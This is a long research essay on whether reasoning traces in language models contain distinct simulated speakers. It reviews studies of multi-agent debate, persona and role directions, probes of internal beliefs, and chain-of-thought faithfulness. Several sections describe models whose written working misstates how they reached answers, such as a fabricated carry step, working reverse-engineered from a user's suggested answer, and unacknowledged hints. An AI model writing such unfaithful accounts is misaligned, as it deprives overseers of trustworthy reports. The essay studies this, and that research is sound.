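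Researchers could build all four sets from one collection of exploratory dialogues. A model would rewrite each dialogue as a monologue, keeping every equation in the same order, which a program could check. Deleting the failed attempts from both versions would then produce the direct sets. These examples would be shorter, so the researchers would also need to match the total amount of text, perhaps by adding more direct examples. They should put the descriptions of the speakers in a separate condition, because an invented biography of a mathematician might affect learning by itself.

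The strategy reading predicts that the two sets with correction will do about equally well and that both will beat the direct sets. The simulated-speakers reading predicts an additional benefit from dialogue, probably larger when the examples include correction, because a second speaker then has something to object to. The speech-pattern reading predicts that performance will depend on whether an example contains phrases that prompt a check. A monologue with "Wait, that's 12 short" should therefore do as well as a dialogue with the same words, while one with "20 ≠ 32" might do worse.

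Counting conversational behaviours in the fine-tuned models during the later reinforcement learning would also help. Kim and colleagues chart these counts only for the Qwen model without fine-tuning. If the model trained on monologues caught up while still writing monologues, conversation would be helpful for learning but not necessary. If it caught up only after becoming conversational, their explanation would gain considerable support.

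### Taking the words away

Another way to test the conversational form is to remove some of it from a model that has already learned to reason. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* does this without retraining. At each step, the software sets the probability of the listed reflection words to zero and rescales the rest. In the earlier example, where "Wait" had a probability of 0.4 and "So" had 0.2, blocking "Wait" raises "So" to 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. Across five families of models similar to R1, this shortened traces by up to 27% to 51%, and accuracy held up reasonably well.

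This is strong evidence that a reasoning model doesn't need its most recognisable conversational words. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B also succeeds while hardly using them. But a model can still write a dialogue when a list of words is blocked. It can ask a question and answer it, propose something else with "Let's try", or reject a total with "No". A judge might still find several perspectives in the shortened trace.

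Average accuracy can also fail to show whether the words matter. Cheng and colleagues' count of repeated answers suggests that most rechecking happens after the model already has the right answer, so much of it could be removed without consequence. Suppose 3% of answers are right only because the model wrote "Wait". Removing the word might cut the length by a third and lower accuracy by only 3 points. That is about one problem on a 30-problem competition test, a difference that could easily be chance. A better test would take only the traces in which the model corrected a real mistake, restart each one just before the correction, and compare continuations with and without the words.

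By contrast, D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro improved accuracy by adding prompts to reconsider at points where the model was uncertain. The two results are compatible because blocking removes many useless rechecks along with a few useful ones, while a well-placed prompt adds mostly useful ones. Together they suggest that when a model checks its work matters more than how often it writes words that signal a check.

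Removing words from a trained model also doesn't test whether those words helped it learn, which the mixed account allows. The Qwen results would fit that possibility, since dialogue gave the model an early advantage that later nearly vanished, and perspective shifts became less common late in training in the run without fine-tuning. To test this, researchers could block conversational phrases throughout reinforcement learning instead of only afterwards. If the model learned more slowly but reached the same accuracy, the phrases would be useful for learning but not necessary for reaching that accuracy.

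### When the speakers really are separate

Several copies of a language model can also hold an actual discussion, an approach that Du, Li and colleagues (2023) developed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each copy answers a question separately, reads the others' answers, and then revises its own, usually for a couple of rounds. In the paper's experiments, debate gave better answers than either a single copy or a majority vote on tasks such as arithmetic and school maths.

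Voting is an important comparison because it uses several answers without any discussion. If three copies are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right with probability

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

and with five copies the figure rises to about 0.68. A debate that improves accuracy from 60% to 65% may therefore have gained nothing from the exchange of arguments.

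Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects in *Debate or Vote*. Across seven benchmarks, majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate. They also gave a mathematical argument for why discussion might not help on average. A simplified version treats each copy's belief as a tally. Suppose a copy has 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from copies with the same beliefs and adds one point for each. On average, three of those answers are right and two are wrong, and its belief in the right answer becomes

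(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

which is where it started. Some groups will drift towards the right answer and others towards the wrong one, but the average stays the same. The technical name for such a process is a martingale.

The argument assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. If each right answer counted for 1.5 points because its reasoning was easier to confirm, the new belief would average about (6 + 4.5) / (10 + 4.5 + 2), or 0.64, and further rounds would help more. Choi, Zhu and Li found that debate improved when they changed the process to favour corrections. Debate can also favour wrong answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that it sometimes lowered accuracy, because models gave up correct answers to agree with the others.

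These results weaken one argument for a society of thought, that discussion among several speakers generally improves answers. Much of the measured benefit came from collecting independent answers, which a single trace can't do because the model writes each voice with everything the earlier voices said in its context. A trace can still reproduce the exchange itself, but the exchange contributed little in the debates that Choi, Zhu and Li studied.

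But a reasoning trace has two advantages over those debates. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when a correction leads to the right answer, so it may favour good corrections, which ordinary debate doesn't. And in Countdown the model can check every proposal against the target. If it can recognise a right answer, three independent attempts, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, succeed with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, compared with 0.648 for a vote. That gain depends on reliable checking, and it would be the same if one voice made all three attempts.

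A fair test of a single conversational trace would therefore compare it with two alternatives that use the same number of tokens: one long monologue with the same attempts and checks, and several short, separate solutions followed by a vote. If the conversational trace beat the vote but only matched the monologue, the benefit would come from building on earlier attempts rather than from the conversational form.

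## Whether there are distinct speakers inside the model

The number of speakers in a single trace depends on a judge's reading of the text, whereas the copies of a model in a debate run separately and can be counted directly. The labels given to speakers in a trace are also not very stable. Kim and colleagues describe the two personas in their small Countdown model in two different ways. In their main text, one persona is methodical and the other works by trial and error, while reflection on whether the puzzle is solvable mediates between them. In the caption to their personality chart, that reflection is the speciality of one persona. The trial-and-error persona is high in extraversion in the main text but less extraverted than the model's earlier single voice in the caption. Rereading the trace would not show which description is right, so a claim about speakers needs tests of the model's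 internal activity.

### Four tests on one trace

Here is an invented trace for the numbers 3, 6, 8 and 50 and the target 98, under the usual rule that some numbers may stay unused:

> Let's start with 6 × 8, which is 48. Add the 50 and we get 98, and we don't even need the 3. Wait, we have to use every number, so that can't be right. I think we can leave one out, but let's try 50 × 3 anyway. That's 150, so we'd have to lose 52. No, 6 and 8 can't make 52, and we still can't leave out the 3. Where does it say that? We can skip it, so 6 × 8 + 50 = 98.

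It is easy to hear two people here. An optimist makes the proposals and thinks the 3 is optional, while a stickler rejects them and thinks every number has to appear. The optimist objects too, asking the stickler, "Where does it say that?" The example can therefore help distinguish the stickler from a state that the model enters whenever it objects, since that state would be active for both voices.

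The return test checks whether the same internal state comes back when a voice does. If the model contains distinct speakers, some state should appear at "Wait, we have to use every number" and again at "No, 6 and 8 can't make 52", but not at the optimist's objection. The state doesn't have to stay active in between, because the model can look up earlier results.

The ownership test checks whether the model ties each claim to the voice that made it. If it does, a probe at the word "No", before the text mentions the 3 again, should find the stickler's view of the rule more easily than the optimist's, even though the optimist spoke more recently. A tendency to contradict the previous line would produce the same result here, so researchers would also need traces in which the stickler comes back to agree with something.

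The disagreement test checks whether the voices can hold different beliefs at once. If 1 stands for "the 3 is optional" and 0 for "the 3 is required", a model with two speakers has to keep a pair of values, (1, 0), from the stickler's first line onwards. One person who wavers needs only a single level of confidence, which might go from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and back to 0.9 over the trace. If there are two speakers, a probe should be able to recover both values even at a token such as "150", where neither voice is discussing the rule. One careful thinker can also keep both options in mind, so evidence of two speakers would require values tied to the voices and not just to the two sides of the question.

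In the intervention test, a researcher changes one voice's state and checks whether that voice's contributions and the answer change. If the researcher switches the stickler's belief to "optional" just before "No", the stickler should still reject 52 on arithmetic grounds but stop complaining about the 3. Switching the optimist's belief to "required" just before the last objection should make the model give up a correct solution. If either change made both voices more lenient or more strict, the researcher would have altered the model's own view of the rule rather than one speaker's.

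### Directions for characters and traits

Language models have internal states that correspond to characters. Researchers often find them by prompting a model to show a trait, prompting it again to suppress the trait, and taking the difference in average activity. This method resembles the one Ward and colleagues used for backtracking.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues used this method for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Lu, Gallagher and colleagues used similar methods in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) to map a much larger set of characters in three models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They took 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and combined five prompts for each role with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers per role. A judge removed the answers in which the model didn't play the role, and the researchers averaged the model's activity over the rest.

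The resulting role vectors differ along relatively few dimensions, with 4 to 19 components accounting for 70% of the variation. The largest component runs from fantastical characters to roles like the model's default assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant end, the models changed who they claimed to be. Qwen 3 32B normally gave its own name when prompted to act as a debugger and asked what it was called, but under steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. They also found nearly identical components when they ran the base version of one model on the same answers, so models probably learn to distinguish characters before assistant training.

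However, each of these vectors averages over whole answers in which the model plays one character because a prompt told it to, so they don't show whether two characters take turns within a paragraph when the prompt asks for neither. In longer conversations, the latest user message predicted the model's position on the assistant axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from its previous position (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the previous position. That would mean the model works out its character again from the text. But successive messages from one user tend to be alike, so it is hard to rule out that the character persists between them.

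In two of the three models, the second-largest component has "hive" and "swarm" at one end and "teenager" and "amateur" at the other. Researchers could test whether reasoning traces lie closer to the hive end than flat solutions do. That result would not by itself show distinct speakers, because a hive is still one character that calls itself "we".

A direction for a single trait is weaker evidence of distinct speakers than a direction for a character, because one author can write a blunt sentence and then a kind one. A disagreeable reasoner would also need views about the puzzle, some record of what it has already claimed, and an influence on the next step. Steering the trace towards low agreeableness might make "Where does it say that?" ruder without changing either voice's position on the 3. The wider range of personality-related features that Kim and colleagues found under steering has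 the same limitation.

### Roles tracked through a reasoning trace

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for role-like states during reasoning. They defined eight roles: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. They calculated a direction for each from contrasting prompts, such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". As a model worked on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, they measured how strongly its activity pointed in each direction at every token. They call the resulting curves a "polylogue", and state that the word doesn't imply discrete agents or voices.

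On average, the interpreter direction was strongest at the beginning of a response and the arbiter direction at the end, with the explorer and solver directions active throughout the middle. One person solving a problem alone would follow the same order. The roles come from Alan Schoenfeld's theory, which divides mathematical problem solving into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. Herrmann and colleagues gave each episode a name that describes a person, such as "explorer", so the directions could represent activities just as well as people.

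The directions also overlap a good deal. The researchers measured this with the effective rank,

r = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along the i-th independent direction. Eight equal shares give 1 / (8 × 1/64) = 8, while a single share of 100% gives 1. The four models scored between 1.85 and 3.74. Solver and verifier were among the closest pairs, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in size, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and 1 the same line. Those are the two roles that the simulated-speakers reading most needs to keep apart. The overlap may come partly from the method, because the researchers built all eight directions from the same prompt template.

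To check the directions against the text, the researchers had a judging model assign one of eight roles to each paragraph, then ranked the roles by how active their directions were inside the model in that paragraph. A paragraph scores 1 if the judge's role ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random rankings would average 0.34. A stronger baseline always ranks the roles by how common they are in the judge's labels. The table compares the role directions with this baseline and gives the results of a steering experiment. In that experiment, the researchers found which roles in which paragraphs best predicted a correct answer, then pushed the model towards or away from the top five.

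| Model | Match using label frequency | Match using role directions | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The role directions beat the frequency baseline in only two models, and in one of them by only 0.01. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the explorer direction stayed active although the text contained almost no exploration. The model may have explored without writing it down, or the direction may respond to something less specific. Role activity also predicted whether an answer was correct, but not clearly better than activity along random directions did.

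The steering results are mixed. The gains of 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points come from 504 questions per model, without significance tests, and could easily be chance. Phi-4-reasoning's loss of 14.5 points is much too large to be chance, but it shows only that the intervention hurt performance. In the distilled R1 model, the best predictor of a wrong answer was a monitor direction still active at the last token. This fits the strategy reading, because a model that hasn't finished checking its work would presumably show the same pattern whether or not it represented a person who checks.

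Herrmann and colleagues didn't design their study to find speakers, so these results shouldn't count as a failed search. The return test requires two voices that do the same kind of work, such as two verifiers with different views of the rule, and researchers can't distinguish those voices using directions for types of work.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

Research on emotions gives better evidence that a model separates one speaker from another. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. For each of 171 emotions, they calculated four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

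The direction for an angry human during the human's turn was very similar to the one for an angry assistant during the assistant's turn. The two directions for the emotion of whoever was not speaking also resembled each other. But the directions for the current speaker and the other speaker were nearly at right angles, so the model keeps their emotions apart. It distinguishes the speakers by whose turn it is rather than by their identity, and the pattern was the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names.

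If the stickler is annoyed, the annoyance should lie along a present-speaker direction while the stickler talks and along an other-speaker direction once the optimist answers. A researcher looking for one fixed stickler direction could therefore miss a speaker that the model does represent. A good experiment would read both sets of directions from an unlabelled trace. If the model treats "Wait" as a change of speaker, the optimist's satisfaction with 98 should move from one set to the other at that word. The satisfaction should fade without moving if the model treats the trace as one person thinking. The user who posed the puzzle is also an "other speaker", so the experiment would need to rule out the user's emotions.

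Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a sentence that refers to both people again. When a word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, the "calm" direction became active again in later layers, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had therefore tied each emotion to the right person and retrieved it when needed.

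Sofroniew and colleagues found no good evidence that the model keeps a character's emotional state active all the time. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The classifier was right 38.6% of the time for characters who discussed a neutral topic, and between 71% and 83% of the time in the other four conditions. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. But on ordinary documents, the classifier responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers suggest that any lasting state may be stored in earlier results that the model looks up, or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

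One of their examples comes from reasoning without labelled speakers. A user asked Claude to review an attached contract, but there was no attachment. The "surprised" direction was barely active on the user's message and rose sharply in Claude's thinking, at phrases such as "I don't see" and "There's no file". This looks like a single thinker noticing that something is missing. The researchers chose the example from transcripts with especially high activity, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that surprise in a trace needn't be a reaction to another voice. Kim and colleagues had interpreted the feature they steered as one voice's surprise at another.

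### Two beliefs at once

The study closest to the disagreement test is an older one, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). It gave a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, stories about people who may or may not know what has happened. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. A reader who knows about the swap would judge the statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" to be true, but Noor would think it was false.

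The researchers trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that look up information from earlier tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true from the reader's viewpoint. On most heads, they did no better than chance at predicting whether it was true from Noor's, but on a group in the middle layers their accuracy exceeded 80%. A single probe trained to predict both answers together, as one of four true/false combinations, also did reasonably well on some heads. The model could therefore represent two conflicting beliefs at once, at least for a character and an all-knowing reader.

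Zhu and colleagues then steered the model along the direction representing "true for the character, false for the reader". They asked it what the character believed, both in stories where the character had missed the crucial event and in stories where the character had seen it.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Mistral-7B, unsteered | Mistral-7B, steered | DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | DeepSeek-7B, steered |
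|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character missed the event | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Character saw the event | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Both versions of a story right | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Random directions had almost no effect on Mistral. The last row matters most, because a model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would do well on the first row alone. Mistral became much better at distinguishing the two cases, while DeepSeek mostly made fewer errors of one type but more of another.

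This is also a partial success on the intervention test, because changing the representation of a character's belief changed the model's answers about that character. But Noor is a character in a third-person story and doesn't contribute to the model's reasoning, and the model is asked directly about her beliefs. A stickler in a Countdown trace would have to affect the search without the model being asked about the stickler's beliefs.

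The four-way probe could be adapted to Countdown, with the optimist and the stickler as the two viewpoints. In the trace above, the optimist agrees with the rules and the stickler doesn't, so a probe could succeed by detecting only what the rules allow. Half of the puzzles should require every number, so that the stickler is right half the time.

Even agents that really are separate may not have separate beliefs of the kind people have. *Mind or Message?* (2026) examined simulated agents with hidden priorities who talked in pairs. When an agent was asked what its partner believed its priority was, its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although the partner was right about the priority only 51.2% of the time. The paper explains this by saying that both agents relied on a shared representation of the conversation and had no independent model of each other's private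 state. The agents' answers also matched their own true priority 68.8% of the time, which is not reliably different from 72.5%, so some agents may have assumed that their partner knew the truth.

The voices in a reasoning trace share all their text and start with no hidden priorities, so a model could pass the disagreement test by tracking what each voice has said. That would still be more than a change of tone, because the model would have a separate record for each voice, and that record could affect what the voice does next.

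### One network playing several parts

A defender of simulated speakers can reply that they don't require separate modules. One network can play several parts in turn, as role-play accounts of language models have always assumed. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) explains what a part might consist of. If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model can continue it plausibly only by inferring what else an author who believed this would be likely to believe. The model can do this without being committed to the claim itself. As in the role-play accounts, the text narrows the range of possible authors, each with particular beliefs, desires and intentions.

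The reply is correct, and the four tests allow for it because they check for information about speakers anywhere in the network. The reuse of the same emotion directions for any speaker is also what one would expect from a network that plays parts in turn.

But the reply makes the reading easier to satisfy, so it needs a definition of a part. If the stickler exists only while the model writes "Wait" and consists only of a tendency to object, then "playing a stickler" just means checking. A part should include beliefs that affect more than the sentence expressing them.

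*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) suggests that training a model to speak in a certain manner can also give it the beliefs behind that manner. The researchers trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on brief reactions that stemmed from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. On a questionnaire developed by clinicians, the levels they had not trained shifted towards that belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, more than general negativity or similar wording could explain. The training made a lasting change to whole models, so the result doesn't show that a single "Wait" in a trace brings a set of beliefs with it. But if changing a model's tone can also change its beliefs, the results of experiments that steer tone are harder to interpret, because the steering may have changed both.

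Testing for consequences that the trace has not yet mentioned could help show whether the model is playing a part or only adopting a tone. Suppose the trace is given the same numbers, 3, 6, 8 and 50, with the target 100, and reaches 6 × 50 ÷ 3 = 100, which leaves out the 8. If the model is playing a stickler, it should be ready to reject this answer in the stickler's voice and accept it in the optimist's, before either has mentioned the 8. If it has only adopted a brusque tone, without the stickler's beliefs, the wording should be ruder but the verdict should be the same. Researchers could also swap the manners, making the stickler breezy and the optimist curt, and see whether the model's internal state follows the claims or the style.

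Researchers could also present the same trace in three ways: introduced as "Two students solve a puzzle", introduced as "One student thinks aloud", and with no introduction. Suppose a probe learns to tell the voices apart in the two-student version. If it works just as well in the one-student version, it is probably detecting differences in the wording or the task. If it fails there but works on traces the model wrote itself with no introduction, the model is treating its own reasoning more like an exchange than like one person's thoughts. Switching the states the probe found would then show whether the model uses them to reach its answer.

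## Why the text is weak evidence about the process behind it

If the form of a trace showed what had produced it, nobody would need probes to find out whether a model simulates speakers. Researchers could simply count the voices in the text. The main objection to doing so is an underdetermination argument, meaning an argument that the evidence fits several explanations and can't choose between them. It runs:

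1. Different internal processes can produce the same text.
2. Training rewards a model for reaching the right answer, not for describing accurately how it got there.
3. So the form of a trace does not identify the process that caused it.

The first premise shows that a conversational trace can't prove there were speakers. But such traces would still be good evidence of speakers if, say, nine out of ten came from simulated speakers. The premise about training is meant to address this possibility. If nothing in training ties the form of the text to the process that produces it, there is little reason to expect the two to match.

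One way to write down how much the text should count is in odds:

odds of speakers given the text = odds before × P(text | speakers) / P(text | no speakers)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model simulates speakers, and thinks it would write conversationally 90% of the time if it did and 60% of the time if it didn't. The ratio of those percentages is 1.5, so seeing conversational text raises the probability of simulated speakers from 20% to about 27%. The rise should be smaller for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on traces in a conversational style, so it would very probably write that way whether or not it simulated speakers, and the ratio can't be much above 1.

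### Two ways to get 95

The search program for Countdown showed that the first premise holds in principle, and there are real cases in language models. Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59 by following which internal features influenced which others. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other found the sum's last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and points to a total ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

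The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the traced calculation had no carrying step. Nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its calculation. It learned to add because adding helped it predict text that contains sums, and it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations.

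This is weaker evidence against reasoning traces than it may seem, because the model gave a one-word answer without a trace and explained it only afterward. If it had first worked the sum out in writing, the same words that misdescribed its calculation, "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", could have been a real step, because the model could have used the 15 and the 1 when generating later tokens.

The same researchers also found written working that misrepresented how the model got its numbers. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, though it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Internally, the model worked backwards from this claim: 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, so it wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64,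 the model did take the root of 64, and a wrong suggestion didn't alter the result. The written working looks ordinary in both cases. The researchers chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find, and their method misses part of the computation, so the cases show that such mismatches occur but not how often.

### What the reward leaves unchecked

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reports what led the model to its answer. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces. A checker that grades only the final answer can't penalise a false account of how the model found it.

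Training still influences the content of a trace. Rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards correct sums, because later steps draw on earlier ones and a wrong sum in the text can spoil the answer. But it puts no similar pressure on "Wait" to indicate a doubter, a habit or a change of plan, because the correction that follows helps the answer equally in each case.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative speech. They argue that rewarding a model for its answers tends to favour text that is relevant and well supported, as cooperative speech is, but not text that is brief or clear. That would explain why traces usually stay on topic but may run on for pages without revealing that the model already favours an answer.

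Experiments on small models suggest that the written steps can help a model reach its answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, after each step of their solutions to school maths problems and asked for an immediate answer. After one step, the models could answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right, and their accuracy rose gradually as they wrote more steps.

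The text can also help a model without describing anything. Quanta Magazine reports on a 2024 New York University paper in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought, and a reader can't tell from dots whether the process behind them resembles a discussion or a monologue.

The premise about training is also a little too simple for R1, whose developers directly shaped the style of its traces. They did this mainly to please readers, so the conversational form has another cause unrelated to how the model solves problems. The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Training constrains the parts of a trace that later steps rely on, but it doesn't make the trace an accurate description of the model.

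### Which sentences change the answer

Researchers can measure whether a particular sentence affects the outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a distilled version of R1 that has 14 billion weights. They chose 10 maths problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. At each sentence, they restarted the model 100 times from the point just before it. They kept the restarts in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared the final answers with those of continuations that kept the original sentence:

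importance = Σ p(answer | replaced) · log [ p(answer | replaced) / p(answer | kept) ]

The sum runs over all the final answers. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations that keep the sentence and 20 in the other 20%, but answers 19 in 40% of continuations that replace it and 20 in the other 60%. The importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms. A sentence scores 0 if replacing it doesn't change the distribution of final answers.

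Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked scored higher than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, scores calculations highest. The two methods differ because a calculation may supply the answer even though it was almost inevitable once the model had chosen a plan.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model started towards the answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led it to 419,430 and the correct answer. Restarting the model showed that this sentence greatly raised the chance of success. Forcing an immediate answer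 did not reveal this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

These results count against the strongest version of the strategy reading, in which the text only reflects a decision the model has already made. Both sets of continuations start from the same text, and therefore the same internal state. If that state had fixed the plan, replacing one sentence should have made little difference. A defender of this reading could reply that the model decides while writing the sentence, with the outcome depending on sampling. That seems right, but it makes the text part of the decision.

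However, the method has little bearing on conversational form, because Bogdan and colleagues discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original. They measured what happens when the model changes its plan, not when it rewords it. Keeping only the restarts whose replacements have the same meaning but less conversational wording would test the form. The study, which the researchers describe as preliminary, also covered only 20 traces from one model. Its two other measures, based on how later sentences draw on earlier ones, correlated only modestly with the first, at around 0.2.

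### Answers settled before the trace ends

A model sometimes keeps deliberating in writing after its answer has stopped changing. Boppana and colleagues looked for this in gpt-oss-120b and in the May 2025 version of R1, which Kim and colleagues also studied. They tried to predict the model's final choice on multiple-choice questions from each partial trace in three ways: training a probe on the model's internal activity, interrupting the model and making it answer, and having another language model read the text so far and name the answer if the text indicated one.

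On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers matched the final choice well from the start, long before the reading model could identify it. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. For R1, the average difference between the probe's and the reading model's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the two tests was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

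Two of R1's traces illustrate this. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 first favoured the Python 2 answer, then noticed the difference between versions at step 38 and changed its answer, and the probe's reading changed with it. Both traces read as deliberation, so the same model can produce the same kind of text through two quite different processes. These traces support the first premise better than an invented search program does.

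A model may change its early answer, and checking a strong first guess may be worthwhile even if the check confirms it. But on the "New World Order" question, it would be odd to describe the trace as a debate that decided the answer.

Kim and colleagues found far more conversational behaviour on GPQA Diamond, where R1's trace and its internal progress advance together, than on easy logic problems. This favours their view that such traces do useful work, but it doesn't show that the traces do that work through a discussion.

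Boppana and colleagues also asked whether "aha" moments and backtracking coincide with real changes of belief. In 215 of 522 R1 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. In the abstract, they put this more strongly, saying that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large belief shifts. But if all the traces were the same length, roughly a quarter of the changes of direction would fall in the confident traces, where the model presumably had nothing to reconsider.

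The timing is even less clear, which matters because the speech-pattern and strategy readings differ on whether the phrase or the decision comes first. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in writing after a shift in the probe's output, as the strategy reading predicts, but this didn't hold on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the written change tended to come before the internal one, as the speech-pattern reading predicts. The patterns also changed a good deal with the number of steps the researchers counted as close together, so the researchers reached no general conclusion about the order.

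Other work from 2026 gives mixed evidence. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the decision direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often gave plausible reasons in its trace for the choice the researchers had imposed.

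*Why2Speak* (2026) found nearly the opposite for a model's decision on its own task. Until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe of the model's activity predicted the decision no better than a probe given only the text of the problem. It scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the end of the reasoning the score rose to 0.976, but by then the model's activity may just contain what it has already written. When a decision forms evidently depends on the task, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the written reasoning is part of the deliberation or a justification after the fact.

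### Hints that go unmentioned

The usual test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question and checks whether the trace mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should acknowledge it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used this test. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time in this test, and R1 39% of the time.

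Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer. R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its cases, and QwQ-32B in 56.3%. Young gives three likely reasons why the R1 figure is much higher than the earlier one: the new hints were more explicit and so easier to mention, the provider may have been serving an updated R1, and the judge accepted a broader range of wording as an acknowledgement.

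The choice of judge may matter most. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), scored the same traces in three ways. For R1, the share of traces rated faithful was 91.6% with a search for set phrases, 94.8% with the same search backed up by a panel of three language models, and 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. The methods disagreed most on cases involving the professor's opinion. In those cases, across all the models, the search with the panel rated 883 traces faithful that Claude rated unfaithful, and the reverse happened only twice. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these cases, compared with about 54% expected by chance given how often each rated a trace faithful.

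Most of this disagreement comes from using two definitions of a faithful trace. A trace that notes that a professor favours B and then argues for B from chemistry mentions the hint but doesn't present it as the reason. The phrase search detects mentions, while Claude was asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The ranking of the models also changed with the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one and seventh by the other, although *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable.

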